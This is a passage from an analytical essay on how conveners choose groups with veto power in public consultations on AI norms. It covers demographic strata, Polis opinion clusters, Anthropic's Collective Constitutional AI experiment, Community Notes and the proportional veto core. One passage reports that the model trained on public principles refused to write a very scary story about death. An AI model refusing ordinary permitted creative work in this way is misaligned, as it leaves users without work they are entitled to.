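Only listed groups can use a veto, so whoever picks the attributes that define the groups also picks the possible vetoes. Konya's team asked participants how they felt about AI but did not use the answers to define strata. Among those more concerned than excited about AI, only 54% supported the medical policy. If they had been a stratum, the lowest support in any stratum would have been 54% instead of 70%, and the policy would have failed a two-thirds rule. They made up about a quarter of the sample, but 52% of Americans in a 2023 Pew Research Center poll. Because the sample underrepresented them, Konya and colleagues estimate that true support for the policy could be as much as ten points lower than they measured. Worry about AI is an opinion and not a demographic attribute, but the same is largely true of support for a party, which the team did count.

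The categories within an attribute also matter. Hispanic people are 19% of the American population but were only 7% of the sample, too few to meet the minimum of 100 for a stratum. The published results divide race into white, Black and other, so Hispanic and Asian participants share a stratum. For the policy on wars and conflicts, the results group Jewish and Muslim participants together as religious non-Christians, along with a larger number of people who described their religion as "other". That grouping seems especially unsuitable for this policy. The minimum of 100 also weakens the claim that strata are fixed beforehand, because the categories depend partly on how many people from each group take part.

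*Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025), a report on dialogues between Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, gives criteria for choosing attributes. The list should include attributes that are likely to reveal relevant divisions and any needed to judge how representative the participants are, but it should be short enough that no participant can be identified from their answers. These are good criteria, but the first requires the convener to know where the disagreement lies before the dialogue begins, and the need for anonymity makes it harder to count the small groups that might most want a veto.

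Conveners often choose the strata that are easiest to count. Hadfield chose country, gender, age, religion and urban or rural residence partly because the United Nations and Pew publish figures on them for nearly every country. There are no comparable worldwide figures for race, and the figures for religion date from 2010. Some governments don't collect this information. The French census, for example, doesn't cover race or religion, so a convener in France can't use it to check whether a sample has enough Muslims.

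Anthropic's 2023 consultation met the same problem in the United States, even though the census there records race. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) balanced their 1,002 participants by age, gender, income and geography, but could not balance them by race because they relied on the demographic tracking tools of their survey company, PureSpectrum. The consultation grouped people by their votes, so the missing data did not deny any racial group a veto. But if Anthropic had required the consent of each stratum it used to balance the sample, young people and the rich would have had a veto, while Black Americans would not.

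## The case for counting opinion clusters found in voting data

A convener who counts strata has to guess which attributes matter before anyone has voted. Opinion clusters don't require this guess because they are formed after people vote on many statements about the subject, so they reflect how people disagree about it.

Taiwan used this method in a 2015 public consultation about Uber, in which nearly 2,000 people took part. *Polis*, a 2021 paper by Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues on the platform they develop, reports that the participants divided into two clusters, supporters and opponents of Uber. No census records what people think of Uber, and age groups would each have contained members of both clusters, so a proposal could have won a majority in every age group while most of Uber's opponents rejected it. Looking at both clusters also revealed agreement that was easy to miss. Uber's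 opponents tended to deny that taxi drivers had bad manners, but they accepted that taxi services could improve, and both clusters wanted drivers to carry liability insurance for their passengers.

New votes produce new clusters, so the list of groups stays current. A convener who consults the public about medical advice from AI this year and military uses of AI next year can give vetoes to different groups each time. Updating the groups this way partly answers Calhoun's complaint that the framers of 1787 built their institutions around an outdated conflict.

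People also don't have to declare an identity to be counted in a cluster. A gay man in a country that punishes homosexuality can't safely disclose his sexuality on a form, but in an anonymous consultation he can vote on how a model should answer questions about sexuality. A bilingual voter doesn't have to choose a language community, and a French convener doesn't need the religious statistics that the census lacks. If religious women vote alike on a norm about headscarves, they can form a cluster even though nobody thought to define a group by both sex and religion. The software uses only the votes, not the wording of the statements, which is why Polis worked in Traditional Chinese without modification.

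### How Polis forms clusters

The convener writes an opening question and a few seed statements. Participants see one statement at a time and can agree, disagree or pass. They can also submit short statements of their own for others to vote on. The software stores the votes in a matrix with a row for each participant and a column for each statement, recording agreement as 1, disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0.

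Many cells are empty, because most people vote on only some of the statements. The software fills each empty cell with the statement's average vote. If 60 people agreed with a statement, 20 disagreed and 20 passed, everyone who hasn't voted on it gets 0.4. The software leaves out people with fewer than seven votes, because their rows would be almost entirely averages. The Computational Democracy Project, the nonprofit that maintains Polis, calls seven a "magic number" in *Minimum Voting Threshold*, though the minimum is sometimes stricter.

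With 100 statements, each participant's row has 100 numbers, too many to plot. The software uses principal components analysis to reduce them to two. This technique finds the direction in which participants differ most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures most of the remaining difference. A participant's positions along these two directions become their coordinates on a flat map. In the Uber consultation, the first direction corresponded to people's attitude to Uber and captured 22% of the variation in the votes. The second corresponded roughly to their attitude to regulation and captured 6.2%, so the map left out more than 70% of the variation.

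People who voted on few statements land near the centre of the map because the software fills in their missing votes with averages. To correct for this, it multiplies their distance from the centre by √(C/Cₚ), where C is the number of statements and Cₚ is the number that person voted on. Someone who voted on 25 of 100 statements ends up twice as far from the centre. Small and colleagues call this correction "somewhat ad hoc".

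The next step, k-means clustering, divides the people on the map into k clusters. The algorithm starts with k centres, assigns each person to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of the people assigned to it, and repeats the last two steps until the centres stop moving. To save computing time, Polis first forms up to 100 tiny clusters and then combines them into two to five large ones.

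To choose between two, three, four and five, the software uses the silhouette score, which measures how well separated the clusters are. If a is a person's average distance from the others in their own cluster, and b is their average distance from the people in the nearest other cluster, then

silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b).

Someone at an average distance of 1 from their own cluster and 4 from the nearest other cluster scores 0.75, while someone on the border scores about 0. Polis selects the number of clusters with the best score. Because the best number can change as votes arrive, Polis adopts a new number only after it has scored best four times in a row.

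### How group-aware consensus works

Once the clusters exist, Polis estimates the support for each statement in each of them and multiplies the estimates together. If A₉ is the number of people in cluster g who agreed and N₉ is the number who voted, including those who passed, then

group-aware consensus = ∏ (A₉ + 1) / (N₉ + 2),

where ∏ means the product over all clusters. As the Computational Democracy Project explains in *Group Informed Consensus*, adding 1 and 2 makes the estimate ½ when nobody in a cluster has voted on the statement, and keeps a handful of early votes from pushing it to 0 or 1.

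Suppose 198 people in a large cluster and 48 in a small one vote on two norms.

| Norm | Agree in large cluster | Agree in small cluster | Overall support | Group-aware consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give a source for medical claims | 149 of 198 | 34 of 48 | 74% | 150/200 × 35/50 = 0.53 |
| Decline to discuss abortion | 179 of 198 | 9 of 48 | 76% | 180/200 × 10/50 = 0.18 |

The norm on abortion has slightly more support overall but a much lower score, because the small cluster rejects it. Max-min agreement would rank the two norms in the same order. Using data from four public Polis conversations, Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026) found in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* that the two measures usually give similar results when there are two clusters. They can still differ when one cluster is much more supportive than the other. Group-aware consensus ranks support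 of 95% and 55% (a product of 0.52) above 70% in both clusters (0.49), while max-min agreement ranks 70% in both clusters higher.

A statement's score is the product of its estimated support in each cluster, so the score cannot exceed the support in the least supportive cluster. If a convener adopts only statements that score at least 0.5, any cluster with estimated support below 50% can block a statement. This rule is stricter than requiring a majority in each cluster, since 70% support in each of two clusters gives a score of only 0.49. It also becomes stricter as the number of clusters grows.

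### Anthropic's experiment with clusters

Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI experiment used this score to select its principles. Huang and colleagues modified Polis so that people had to vote on 30 statements before adding their own, which reduced duplicates and nonsense. The 1,002 American participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 each. After moderation, 275 statements remained.

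Polis's standard method produced two clusters, which were on the same side on most statements. The average group-aware consensus was 0.64, and individual statements ranged from 0.04 to 0.96. A statement scores 0.64 if 80% of each cluster agrees with it. Huang and colleagues also measured how evenly people divided on each statement, and the median was equivalent to a split of about seven to one.

To set a cut-off, the team counted 95 distinct ideas in the constitution that Anthropic already used for Claude, then took the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95 ideas. This put the cut-off at 0.723. They matched the number of ideas because they thought the training method, which they hadn't changed, was more likely to work with a document of similar length and density. That was a reasonable engineering decision, but it meant that the length of a company document determined how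 much agreement a public statement needed. If Anthropic's constitution had contained 150 ideas, the cut-off would have been lower and each cluster's veto weaker.

In practice, each cluster had a strong veto. To score 0.723, a statement needed an estimated 72.3% support in one cluster if the other was unanimous, or 85% in each if support was equal. A statement with 80% support in each cluster would have failed.

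Huang and colleagues name two statements that failed because the clusters disagreed. One asked the AI to put the common good ahead of individual preferences or rights, and the other asked it to put personal responsibility and individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. Without either, the constitution had no rule about whether the individual or the collective should come first, so the model had to settle such conflicts itself. Other statements, such as those proposing that AI should have emotions or be an ordained minister, failed because too few people supported them overall. Huang and colleagues don't report how many statements had broad overall support but failed because of one cluster, so it is hard to tell how much the clusters changed the result.

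The team merged similar statements among those that passed and reworded them as instructions, which produced 75 principles. Many are hard to object to, and a few are almost empty, such as choosing the response that is "most acceptable" or "most worthwhile". Dong and colleagues found some evidence that a cluster veto doesn't reward vagueness, even though people who disagree can each read a vague statement in their own way. For statements from the Polis conversations about Uber and Austrian climate policy, they asked simulated raters how each one applied to particular cases and treated disagreement between the raters as a sign of ambiguity. More ambiguous statements didn't win more support across the two clusters. However, simulated raters are an imperfect substitute for people, and the test didn't include Anthropic's data.

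Anthropic trained one model on the public's principles and another on its existing constitution, keeping everything else the same. The two did equally well on tests of mathematics and language understanding, and the model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. It also refused to write a very scary story about death, apparently because one of its principles was to choose the "least scary" response. Many people who agree that an AI shouldn't be scary would still want it to write a ghost story if asked. Huang and colleagues didn't train a third model on the statements with the most overall support, so the experiment can't show whether using clusters improved anything.

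### Whether the clusters are found or made

Supporters of clusters can argue that nobody chooses the groups, because they already exist in the votes. Gelauff's *It Takes Three to Converse* (2026) is the best test of this claim so far. He found data from 271 Polis conversations and analysed 119 that had a clear voting period and at least 100 voters.

Polis's clustering method always divides participants into two to five clusters, even if they form a single group. The silhouette score can't correct this, because it compares each cluster with its nearest neighbour and a single cluster has none. If 1,000 people hold similar views, the software will still split them into two groups. A convener who applies a concurrence rule will then give each group a veto, although there may be no minority to protect.

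| Number of clusters | Conversations, as reported by Polis | Conversations, as recomputed by Gelauff |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85 | 70 |
| 3 | 20 | 15 |
| 4 | 6 | 15 |
| 5 | 3 | 12 |
| Total | 114 | 112 |

In three quarters of the conversations, the reported number of clusters was two, the smallest possible. Some publics do divide into two camps, as Taiwan's did over Uber. But Gelauff recomputed the number from the final votes, keeping the same range of two to five. His result matched the reported number in 70 of the 112 conversations he could compare, and was higher in 33 and lower in 9.

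The difference arises because Polis updates its map while people are still voting. Each update starts from the axes and cluster centres of the previous one, which is fast and keeps the display stable. But two consultations with the same final votes could end with different clusters if the votes arrived in a different order or the convener removed statements at different times. Gelauff got identical results in about 98% of cases when he varied the starting point, so random variation there does not explain the difference.

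Gelauff doesn't claim that his cluster counts are more correct than the reported ones. For someone who only wants a picture of public opinion, three clusters may be as useful as two. Under a concurrence rule, however, each cluster has a veto, so his counts would have changed the number of vetoes in 42 of the 112 conversations. Even where the counts matched, the clusters may have had different members. Gelauff couldn't reconstruct the reported clusters from the exported data, which contain the final state of the analysis but not the steps that led to it. So if a convener announced that a cluster had blocked a norm, the losing side couldn't use the export to check whether Polis had formed that cluster correctly.

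The map of opinion clusters also rests on sparse data. In conversations where participants kept adding statements, the median participant voted on about 15% of the statements available to them, so most of their row in the voting data consisted of averages. A quarter of all participants cast no more than six votes in their first session. Unless they came back or had voted on every available statement, Polis would generally have left them out of the clusters. The clusters therefore divide only the more active voters into groups, and anyone left out would have no share in a group's veto.

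Polis's developers also influence which statements people vote on, because the software chooses the next statement each participant sees. Its formula favours statements that are new, that separate people on the map, or that others have agreed with. Other things being equal, a statement with ten agreements gets 121 times the weight of one with ten disagreements. A bug turned this weighting off between March 2025 and July 2026, so the same public could have produced different data in 2024 and 2025.

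The clusters can still reflect real divisions. If two camps vote in opposite ways on most statements, as Uber's supporters and opponents did on many statements, almost any method will separate them. The risk of arbitrary clusters is greatest when opinions vary gradually, because the algorithm then has to divide people where there is no clear gap. A convener could publish the clusters with their silhouette score, which measures how well separated they are, and could decide in advance not to give any cluster a veto if the score is too low.

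### How the convener shapes the clusters

Clusters can only reflect disagreement about the statements on the ballot, which the convener heavily influences. Suppose 200 people vote on the norm "An AI model should discuss assisted dying with any adult who asks". Half of them are religious, and half of both the religious and the non-religious voters trust AI companies.

| | Trust AI companies | Distrust AI companies | Total |
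|---|---|---|---|
| Not religious | 45 of 50 (90%) | 40 of 50 (80%) | 85 of 100 (85%) |
| Religious | 20 of 50 (40%) | 15 of 50 (30%) | 35 of 100 (35%) |
| Total | 65 of 100 (65%) | 55 of 100 (55%) | 120 of 200 (60%) |

If most of the other statements concern religion and morality, religious and non-religious people will vote differently on them and probably form the two clusters. The norm then fails, with 35% support among religious people. If most of the other statements concern corporate power, the clusters will probably separate people who trust the companies from those who don't, and the norm passes with 65% support in one cluster and 55% in the other. The convener can produce either result, perhaps unintentionally, without changing the norm or anyone's vote on it.

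Seed statements are the most direct form of this influence. In Gelauff's data, conveners wrote a median of 23 of them before voting began, and most added more during it. The opening seeds made up 17.6% of the final statements in the median conversation. People disagreed in 29% of votes on opening seeds, compared with 17% of votes on participants' statements. Since the map's axes follow disagreement, the seeds probably affect the clusters disproportionately, though Gelauff didn't test this.

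In Anthropic's experiment, the team wrote 21 seed statements and tried to include a range of views. Huang and colleagues think these are unlikely to have made a material difference, because there were 275 statements in the end and only the earliest voters were especially likely to see the seeds. But at least nine of the 21 appear in the final constitution, lightly reworded or merged with similar statements. Five of those nine came from Anthropic's existing constitution, including ones against threats and torture, so the team itself introduced some of the roughly 50% overlap between the two documents. Participants might have proposed the same principles anyway, because they are popular.

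The seeds were also a source of disagreement between the clusters. Huang and colleagues give two examples of statements that divided them, on the common good and individual liberty, and both were seeds. They were among eight seeds that the team had marked as potentially controversial, along with others on free speech, marginalised communities and democracy. Seven of the eight have no close counterpart in the final text. The two clusters may therefore partly reflect how Americans responded to a political argument that the team introduced. This weakens the claim that the groups emerged from the public alone, though it isn't necessarily a fault, since seeds that everyone accepted would have hidden real disagreements.

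Moderation gives conveners a second way to influence the clusters, because Polis ignores votes on rejected statements when it forms clusters. Across most of Gelauff's conversations, conveners rejected about 45% of participants' statements, though a few large conversations account for much of this and the typical rate was lower. Some evidence suggests that conveners used this power fairly. Among rejected statements that had already received at least ten votes from other people, agreement was about nine points lower than for comparable statements, mainly because more people had passed. Disagreement was not significantly higher, so conveners seem to have removed mostly unclear or irrelevant statements rather than provocative ones.

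That evidence doesn't cover statements that nobody could vote on. About half of the conversations used strict moderation, in which participants see a new statement only after the convener approves it. If the convener rejects a statement, there are no votes to show whether it would have divided people. Small and colleagues acknowledge that moderation can introduce bias and that the platform relies on "benevolent moderators".

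Even a well-meaning moderator has to make debatable choices. Anthropic's team removed the statement "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no means of doing so. That was a sensible reason to leave it out of the training principles, but people could still have voted on it. Their votes might have shown a split between those who worry about crime and those who worry about surveillance. AI agents can now send emails and fill in forms, so the question has become practical.

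Finally, the convener decides whom to invite. In Taiwan, the organisers invited taxi drivers and Uber drivers and advertised on Facebook to reach a wider public, so it isn't surprising that the main division was over Uber. The largest conversation that Gelauff analysed had over 33,000 participants, but it was a consultation of early supporters by Aufstehen, a left-wing German movement. The clusters could show how those supporters differed, but not how Germans as a whole did.

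Anthropic's team admitted only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with family or friends. Pilot runs without this filter had produced many useless answers. Huang and colleagues assumed that the filter would not bias the sample too much, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But 42% had not, and hearing of ChatGPT is a much lower bar than reading about generative AI and discussing it. People who knew little about AI may have had worries of their own, but they could not form or influence a cluster. Clusters remove the need to list groups in advance, but a convener still needs something like strata or nations to check who is missing.

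### The developers' replies and the unanswered test

Polis's developers concede much of this. The Computational Democracy Project warns that group-aware consensus can vary significantly with the clusters, so the clustering algorithm needs to be chosen carefully. In *Opinion Groups*, the project accepts that there is no one "right way" to detect groups. It calls k-means old, simple and very limited in the patterns it can find, but defends it as predictable and easy to interpret. According to the project's *Opinion Group*, a convener could also define a group without an algorithm, using people's answers to a few hand-picked statements.

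Polis's developers have refused to let conveners set the number of clusters by hand. In *Confused user experience with Polis*, a discussion on the software site GitHub, a developer explains that a convener could use this control to bias the results towards a "desired" narrative. The developer also encourages users to export the data and try other algorithms, and describes Polis as primarily a tool for collecting data.

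Withholding control over the number of clusters prevents the simplest kind of gerrymandering, in which a convener tries two, three and four clusters and keeps whichever number lets a favoured norm pass. A convener can still get the same effect by choosing the seeds or invitations, or by exporting the votes, clustering them in several ways and publishing only one result. Gelauff's main advice is that conveners run their own analysis after voting closes. He is right that the final votes should be analysed again, but this gives conveners back the freedom that the developers wanted to deny them and makes selective publication harder to police.

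A convener could publish the algorithm, the range of cluster numbers and the cut-off before voting begins, then run that analysis once on the complete data. The groups would still depend on technical choices, but the convener could no longer make those choices after seeing the results. Medical researchers register their plans before a trial for a similar reason. Anyone with the votes could also check the outcome. The plan could allow for a single cluster, in which case ordinary majority support would be enough.

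Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, object to using such results in binding decisions. They argue that no "collective will" exists independently of the procedure used to measure it, and that different reasonable procedures give different pictures of it. Such a picture can help people understand each other and find common ground, but in their view it should inform decisions, not determine them. This is a serious objection to a concurrence rule, since a veto turns one of several possible pictures into a decision. But if the results are only advisory, somebody still has to decide, and for an AI model this will usually be the company. A cluster veto with published rules may protect a minority only crudely, but the minority has no protection if the company is free to ignore the results.

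Anthropic's experiment would be a good test of how much the choice of clusters matters in practice. Huang and colleagues published the anonymised votes and their calculations, and suggested that others test how sensitive the results are to the choice of method. Nobody appears to have published a re-run with other clusterings. Dong and colleagues used public Polis data from other conversations for their study of ambiguity, and kept the clusters that Polis had formed.

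Much of this test would be simple. A researcher could divide the participants into three, four or five clusters, try a different algorithm, or leave out the 21 seeds when drawing the map, and rank the 275 statements again each time. Because scores fall as clusters are added, the researcher should compare the statements that supply the top 95 ideas in each ranking instead of applying the 0.723 cut-off throughout. If the lists were nearly the same, the way the clusters were formed would have made little difference to this constitution. If they differed a lot, some of the principles that Anthropic attributed to the public would have been included because of the software's settings.

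## The case for protecting minorities without fixed groups

Whether the groups are nations, strata or opinion clusters, someone has to choose which ones to list. If that person can always choose a list that suits them, it may be safest to have no list and to protect every set of people that is large enough and agrees strongly enough.

Fixed groups also leave some people's objections with no effect. In the vote on religious jokes, 24 of the norm's 38 opponents belonged to the smaller language community and 14 to the larger one. The 14 didn't affect the result because 80% of their own community was in favour. Without groups, all 38 objections would count together.

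Giving every set of people a full veto would give one to each individual, and then almost nothing would pass. A design without fixed groups therefore needs some other limit. The Community Notes model discounts the support a statement gets from taking one side of the main disagreement. The proportional veto core lets larger sets of people block more options.

### How the Community Notes model works

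Community Notes began in 2021 as a Twitter pilot called Birdwatch. It first showed a note as helpful if 84% of its ratings were favourable, so a lopsided crowd of raters could get a note shown without persuading anyone on the other side. Its developers replaced this rule with a model that infers from past ratings who tends to disagree with whom. *The Making of Community Notes*, by Baxter, Coleman and other members of the team that built it, explains that nobody defines a political axis in advance.

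Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, set out the model. Applied to votes on statements, with agreement counted as 1 and disagreement as 0, it is

predicted vote = overall intercept + person intercept + statement intercept + (person factor × statement factor).

The overall intercept is the general tendency to agree, and the person intercept is how much more or less readily one person agrees than others do. The factors are positions on a line that represents the main disagreement. Their product raises the prediction if the person and the statement are on the same side of zero and lowers it if they are on opposite sides. The statement intercept is the support that remains after the model has accounted for the other terms, so a high one means that people like the statement for reasons unrelated to the main disagreement.

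Suppose 80 people have a factor of 1 and 20 have a factor of −1. For simplicity, let the overall intercept be 0.5 and each person's intercept be 0.

| Norm | Agree among the 80 | Agree among the 20 | Overall support | Statement intercept | Statement factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse to write political satire | 72 (90%) | 4 (20%) | 76% | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| Label political satire as satire | 60 (75%) | 13 (65%) | 73% | 0.20 | 0.05 |

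For the first norm, the model predicts 0.5 + 0.05 + 0.35 = 0.9 for the larger side and 0.5 + 0.05 − 0.35 = 0.2 for the smaller one, which matches the votes. The ban has more support overall, but the label has a much higher intercept. In this simple case, the intercept depends on the plain average of the two sides' support, so the 80 people get no extra weight for being the larger side.

The software estimates all these values together, choosing the ones that bring its predictions closest to the actual votes, with a penalty for values far from zero. The penalty is five times as heavy for intercepts as for factors, so the software explains as much of the voting as it can by people taking sides before it raises an intercept. If only the 80 people vote on a norm and 90% of them agree, that is 0.4 above the overall intercept. The votes alone can't show whether the norm is popular with everyone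 or only with that side. With this penalty, the software assigns five sixths of the 0.4 to the factor and one sixth, about 0.07, to the intercept. However many of the 80 vote, the intercept stays low until people on the other side agree too.

Twitter showed a note publicly if its intercept was at least 0.40 and labelled it unhelpful at −0.08 or below. Notes in between needed more ratings. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) reproduced the algorithm with the same cut-offs. X's current system has further conditions, including that a note's factor must be within 0.5 of zero, according to *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026).

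Unlike Polis, the model doesn't sort people into clusters, so someone with mixed views can have a factor near zero. But it doesn't give either side a strict veto. A norm with 95% support among the 80 and 45% among the 20 would have an intercept of 0.20, the same as the label on satire, even though most of the smaller side rejected it.

Some evidence suggests that the model finds broader agreement than a plain supermajority. In December 2021, Wojcik and colleagues surveyed 7,387 Twitter users and compared notes chosen by this kind of model with baselines that included the 84% rule. Democrats found the model's notes about three percentage points more helpful, and Republicans about ten points. People who saw one of these notes were 41% less likely to agree with the misleading tweet, while those who saw a note chosen by supermajority were 22% less likely. The team used the same survey to choose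 its algorithm, so luck may explain part of the advantage. In a later survey, nearly 80% of Democrats but close to half of Republicans found the chosen notes helpful. That survey included notes that scored too low for Twitter to display, but Republicans with a veto might well have blocked the set.

Konya and colleagues used both the model and max-min agreement across demographic groups in their dialogues between Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders. They worried that, with many groups, one wrong prediction about a subgroup could exclude a statement that bridged the main divide, so they kept statements that did well on either measure. This kept some statements that a prediction error would have excluded, but it could equally have admitted ones that a subgroup really did dislike. In the final vote, every collective statement had at least 84% support on each side of the conflict.

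### Disagreement along a second line

The model protects a minority only if the factor captures what sets that minority apart. Otherwise, it comes close to rating norms by their overall support. Suppose the factor separates left from right, and a fifth of the people on each side are religious. A norm has the support of 10% of the religious people and 90% of everyone else. Support is then 74% on both sides, so the norm has a factor of 0 and an intercept of 0.24. The model rates this norm above the label on satire, although 90% of religious people reject it.

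Wojcik and colleagues used a single factor because they had little data and a second one barely improved the model's accuracy. They expected to add more as the number of contributors grew. Andreou and Sirivianos tested whether one is still enough, using 212.9 million ratings by 1.07 million people. They fitted the model with different numbers of factors and measured how well each version predicted ratings they had set aside. On a smaller, more recent dataset, a second factor reduced the error by 6.0% and a third reduced it by 0.3%.

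They interpret the first factor as left against right and the second as trust in institutions, because notes on COVID vaccines and the war in Ukraine lie furthest along the second. The second factor captures more than views on those two subjects. When they estimated people's positions without using notes on either subject, the positions still helped to predict how the same people rated notes on both.

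Among notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided left from right, X published 71.5% of those that divided people least along the second line, but only 11.7% of those that divided them most. So X's system usually withheld notes that split people by their trust in institutions, even though its models have no separate factor for that trust. Adding the second factor hardly changed these notes' intercepts, so a two-factor model with the same cut-off wouldn't have published them either. The result could differ for a small minority, such as the religious people in the example, because a large majority can keep the average high.

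The single factor does hide why a note failed. A note that everyone finds mediocre and one that half the raters like and half dislike can both have a low intercept and a factor near zero. To revise a failed norm, a convener would need to know which of these had happened and whom to ask for better wording.

Adding factors is the obvious reply, but somebody then has to decide how to use them. With two factors, requiring agreement across both dividing lines would be stricter than the present rule, while accepting agreement across either would be more permissive. Andreou and Sirivianos leave that choice open. The number of factors, at least, can be based on a public test, since anyone with the voting data can check whether another factor improves predictions. The test is necessary because when Andreou and Sirivianos shuffled the ratings at random, a two-factor model still divided the variation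 evenly between two meaningless lines.

Very active raters also strongly influence where the lines between groups fall. On X, the busiest 10% contributed 61.5% of the ratings. A convener could reduce this influence by asking everyone to vote on the same number of statements. X has also had to add defences against coordinated raters, such as detecting cliques of accounts that rate together, according to *Gaming Consensus* (2026).

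### How the proportional veto core works

The economist Hervé Moulin proposed a different kind of protection in 1981. His idea applies when people rank a list of options and the convener must choose one. Any set of people can form a coalition. If it makes up a share t of the population, it blocks an option when there is a set of other options such that

- every member of the coalition prefers everything in the set to that option, and
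- the set contains more than 1 − t of all the options.

The proportional veto core consists of the options that no coalition blocks. With ten options, a coalition of 30% of people can block an option if all its members prefer the same eight or more others to it. If they share the same two least favourite options, they can block both. They can't block any member's third-worst option, because that member prefers only seven others to it.

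| Coalition's share of the population | Options that all members must prefer | Options it can block |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | More than 9 | 0 |
| 11% | 9 | 1 |
| 30% | 8 | 2 |
| 31% | 7 | 3 |
| 51% | 5 | 5 |
| 70% | 4 | 6 |
| 100% | 1 | 9 |

Suppose the options are ten wordings of a norm on religious jokes, from 1, the strictest, to 10, the most permissive. Of 100 people, 70 rank the wordings from 1 to 10, with their favourite first, and the other 30 rank them in the opposite order. The minority blocks wordings 1 and 2, and the majority blocks 5 to 10. Only 3 and 4 remain, so the result is closer to what the majority wants, but the majority can't impose its favourite. If the split were 51 to 49, the majority would block 6 to 10 and the minority would block 1 to 4, leaving only wording 5.

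Nobody had to identify the camps beforehand. The 30 would still block the same two wordings if 14 of them lived in one country and 16 in another, or if they shared only their opinion of the jokes. A person can also belong to many coalitions, so a religious woman can help block one option with other women and another with religious men.

With a finite list of options, the core always contains at least one, while a concurrence rule can reject them all and leave the developer's existing text in place. But under the core, a coalition can't refuse the whole list. If 30% of people find all ten wordings unacceptable, they can still block only the worst two.

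### Finding an option that no coalition blocks

An AI norm usually has far too many possible wordings for people to rank them all. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) extends the veto core to this case. It assumes a source of statements, such as a language model with a fixed prompt, that produces some statements more often than others. A coalition that makes up a share t of the population can then block a statement if its members all prefer a set of other statements that together account for more than 1 − t of what the source produces.

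In their procedure, the convener draws a sample of statements from the source, then picks a person at random and asks which statement they like least. The convener removes that statement, picks another person at random, and continues until one statement is left.

The last statement is safe because everyone who was asked removed something they liked less. Suppose there are ten statements and nine people each remove one. To block the survivor, three of the nine, a third of the voters, would need at least seven statements that all three prefer to it. But each of them removed a different statement while the survivor was still available, and likes that statement less than the survivor. Excluding those three statements and the survivor leaves at most six that all three could prefer, so they can't block it.

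Chooi and colleagues also prove how well a sample can represent everyone. They allow some slack, ε, so that a coalition must prefer more than 1 − t + ε of the statements. The slack is necessary because, with infinitely many statements, a coalition might block every one. The required sample size grows roughly with 1/ε² but doesn't depend on the size of the population. For a slack of ten percentage points and 95% confidence, their formula still requires nearly 10,800 statements, and the first person would have to read all of them to find the worst.

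This guarantee is for the hardest cases, and much smaller samples worked well in simulations by Chooi and colleagues. For each of six political topics, they had GPT-5 mini play 100 people with different backgrounds, write a statement for each person, and rank all 100 statements from each person's point of view. The voting rules could use only 20 of the people and 20 of the statements. The researchers then calculated how much slack the winning statement would need so that no coalition among all 100 people could block it. Lower figures are better, and the table gives averages for the three most polarising topics.

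| Method | How it chooses | Abortion | Electoral College | Healthcare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veto by consumption | People gradually eliminate what they like least | 0.08% | 0.00% | 0.03% |
| Borda count | Each place in a ranking earns points | 0.75% | 0.23% | 0.05% |
| Schulze | Majorities compare the statements in pairs | 1.08% | 0.40% | 0.30% |
| Instant runoff | The statement with the fewest first choices drops out each round | 2.03% | 2.33% | 0.63% |
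| Plurality | The most first choices win | 8.65% | 4.60% | 1.58% |
| Random choice | Chance | 6.09% | 1.08% | 0.82% |

Veto by consumption is a variant of the removal procedure and is designed to find an option in the core, so its success is unsurprising. Plurality did worse than a random choice on all six topics, presumably because one faction's favourite statement can rank near the bottom for many other people. Borda count did well on most topics and is much easier to explain to the public than veto by consumption. The simulated people may be more predictable than real ones, but Chooi and colleagues found that the methods ranked in the same order in data from real elections and surveys.

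### Who supplies the options

A coalition's power depends on the list of options, so a convener can weaken a minority without redrawing any group. Suppose a coalition of 30% of voters dislikes two of ten wordings and blocks both. The convener then adds ten lightly edited versions of those two. Although no voter has changed their mind, the coalition now dislikes 12 of the 20 wordings and can block only five, so seven of them survive.

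Chooi and colleagues accept that the source of statements must be broadly acceptable to the voters, but they don't think ignoring duplicates is the answer. Suppose a language model writes a neutral summary 99 times and an insult to a minority once. If a rule counts the 99 summaries as one option, a slim majority that prefers the insult can choose it. Under the veto core, the insult is only 1% of the statements, so any coalition of more than 1% of voters can block it if all its members prefer the summaries. This argument works only if the source rarely produces insults. If it produced them 40% of the time, the minority would need more than 40% of voters to block them.

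One solution is to let the population supply the options. In the simulations, each person contributed one statement, so a convener couldn't flood the list without recruiting extra people. A real consultation could also take one statement from each person, although the convener would still decide whom to invite and which statements to remove as spam. Polis conveners make the same choices, but Polis also has to divide people into groups, which the veto core doesn't require.

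Asking a language model to write the compromise worked fairly well for mixed groups of simulated voters, but badly when all the voters were conservative. A statement on abortion by a GPT model given only the topic needed an average slack of 1.0% for the mixed groups and 27.8% for the conservative ones, where a statement chosen at random needed 17.5%. Describing the 20 sampled voters to the model reduced the conservative figure to 10.7%, while veto by consumption needed only 0.1%. Chooi and colleagues suggest that these models do badly with voters who differ from the general population because developers train them to suit that population. A company that relied on its own model to find common ground could therefore fail the communities that most need protection.

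### Communities that want a right of their own

Neither design gives a named community a right it can invoke. Kurdish speakers can't demand that a norm win their consent, because neither design recognizes them as a group. The veto core also offers little to a small community, however badly a norm might hurt it. Indigenous Australians are nearly 4% of Australia's population, so in a national vote on ten wordings they couldn't block any by themselves. With 100 wordings, they could block three if they all agreed on which were worst. Square-root weighting, which gives small groups more than their proportional share, would help them more, but it requires a list of groups.

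Iris Marion Young's case for group vetoes rests on oppression, which a formula based on size and agreement can't measure. Such a formula gives the same power to 4% of the population who have suffered centuries of discrimination as to 4% who dislike a model's tone.

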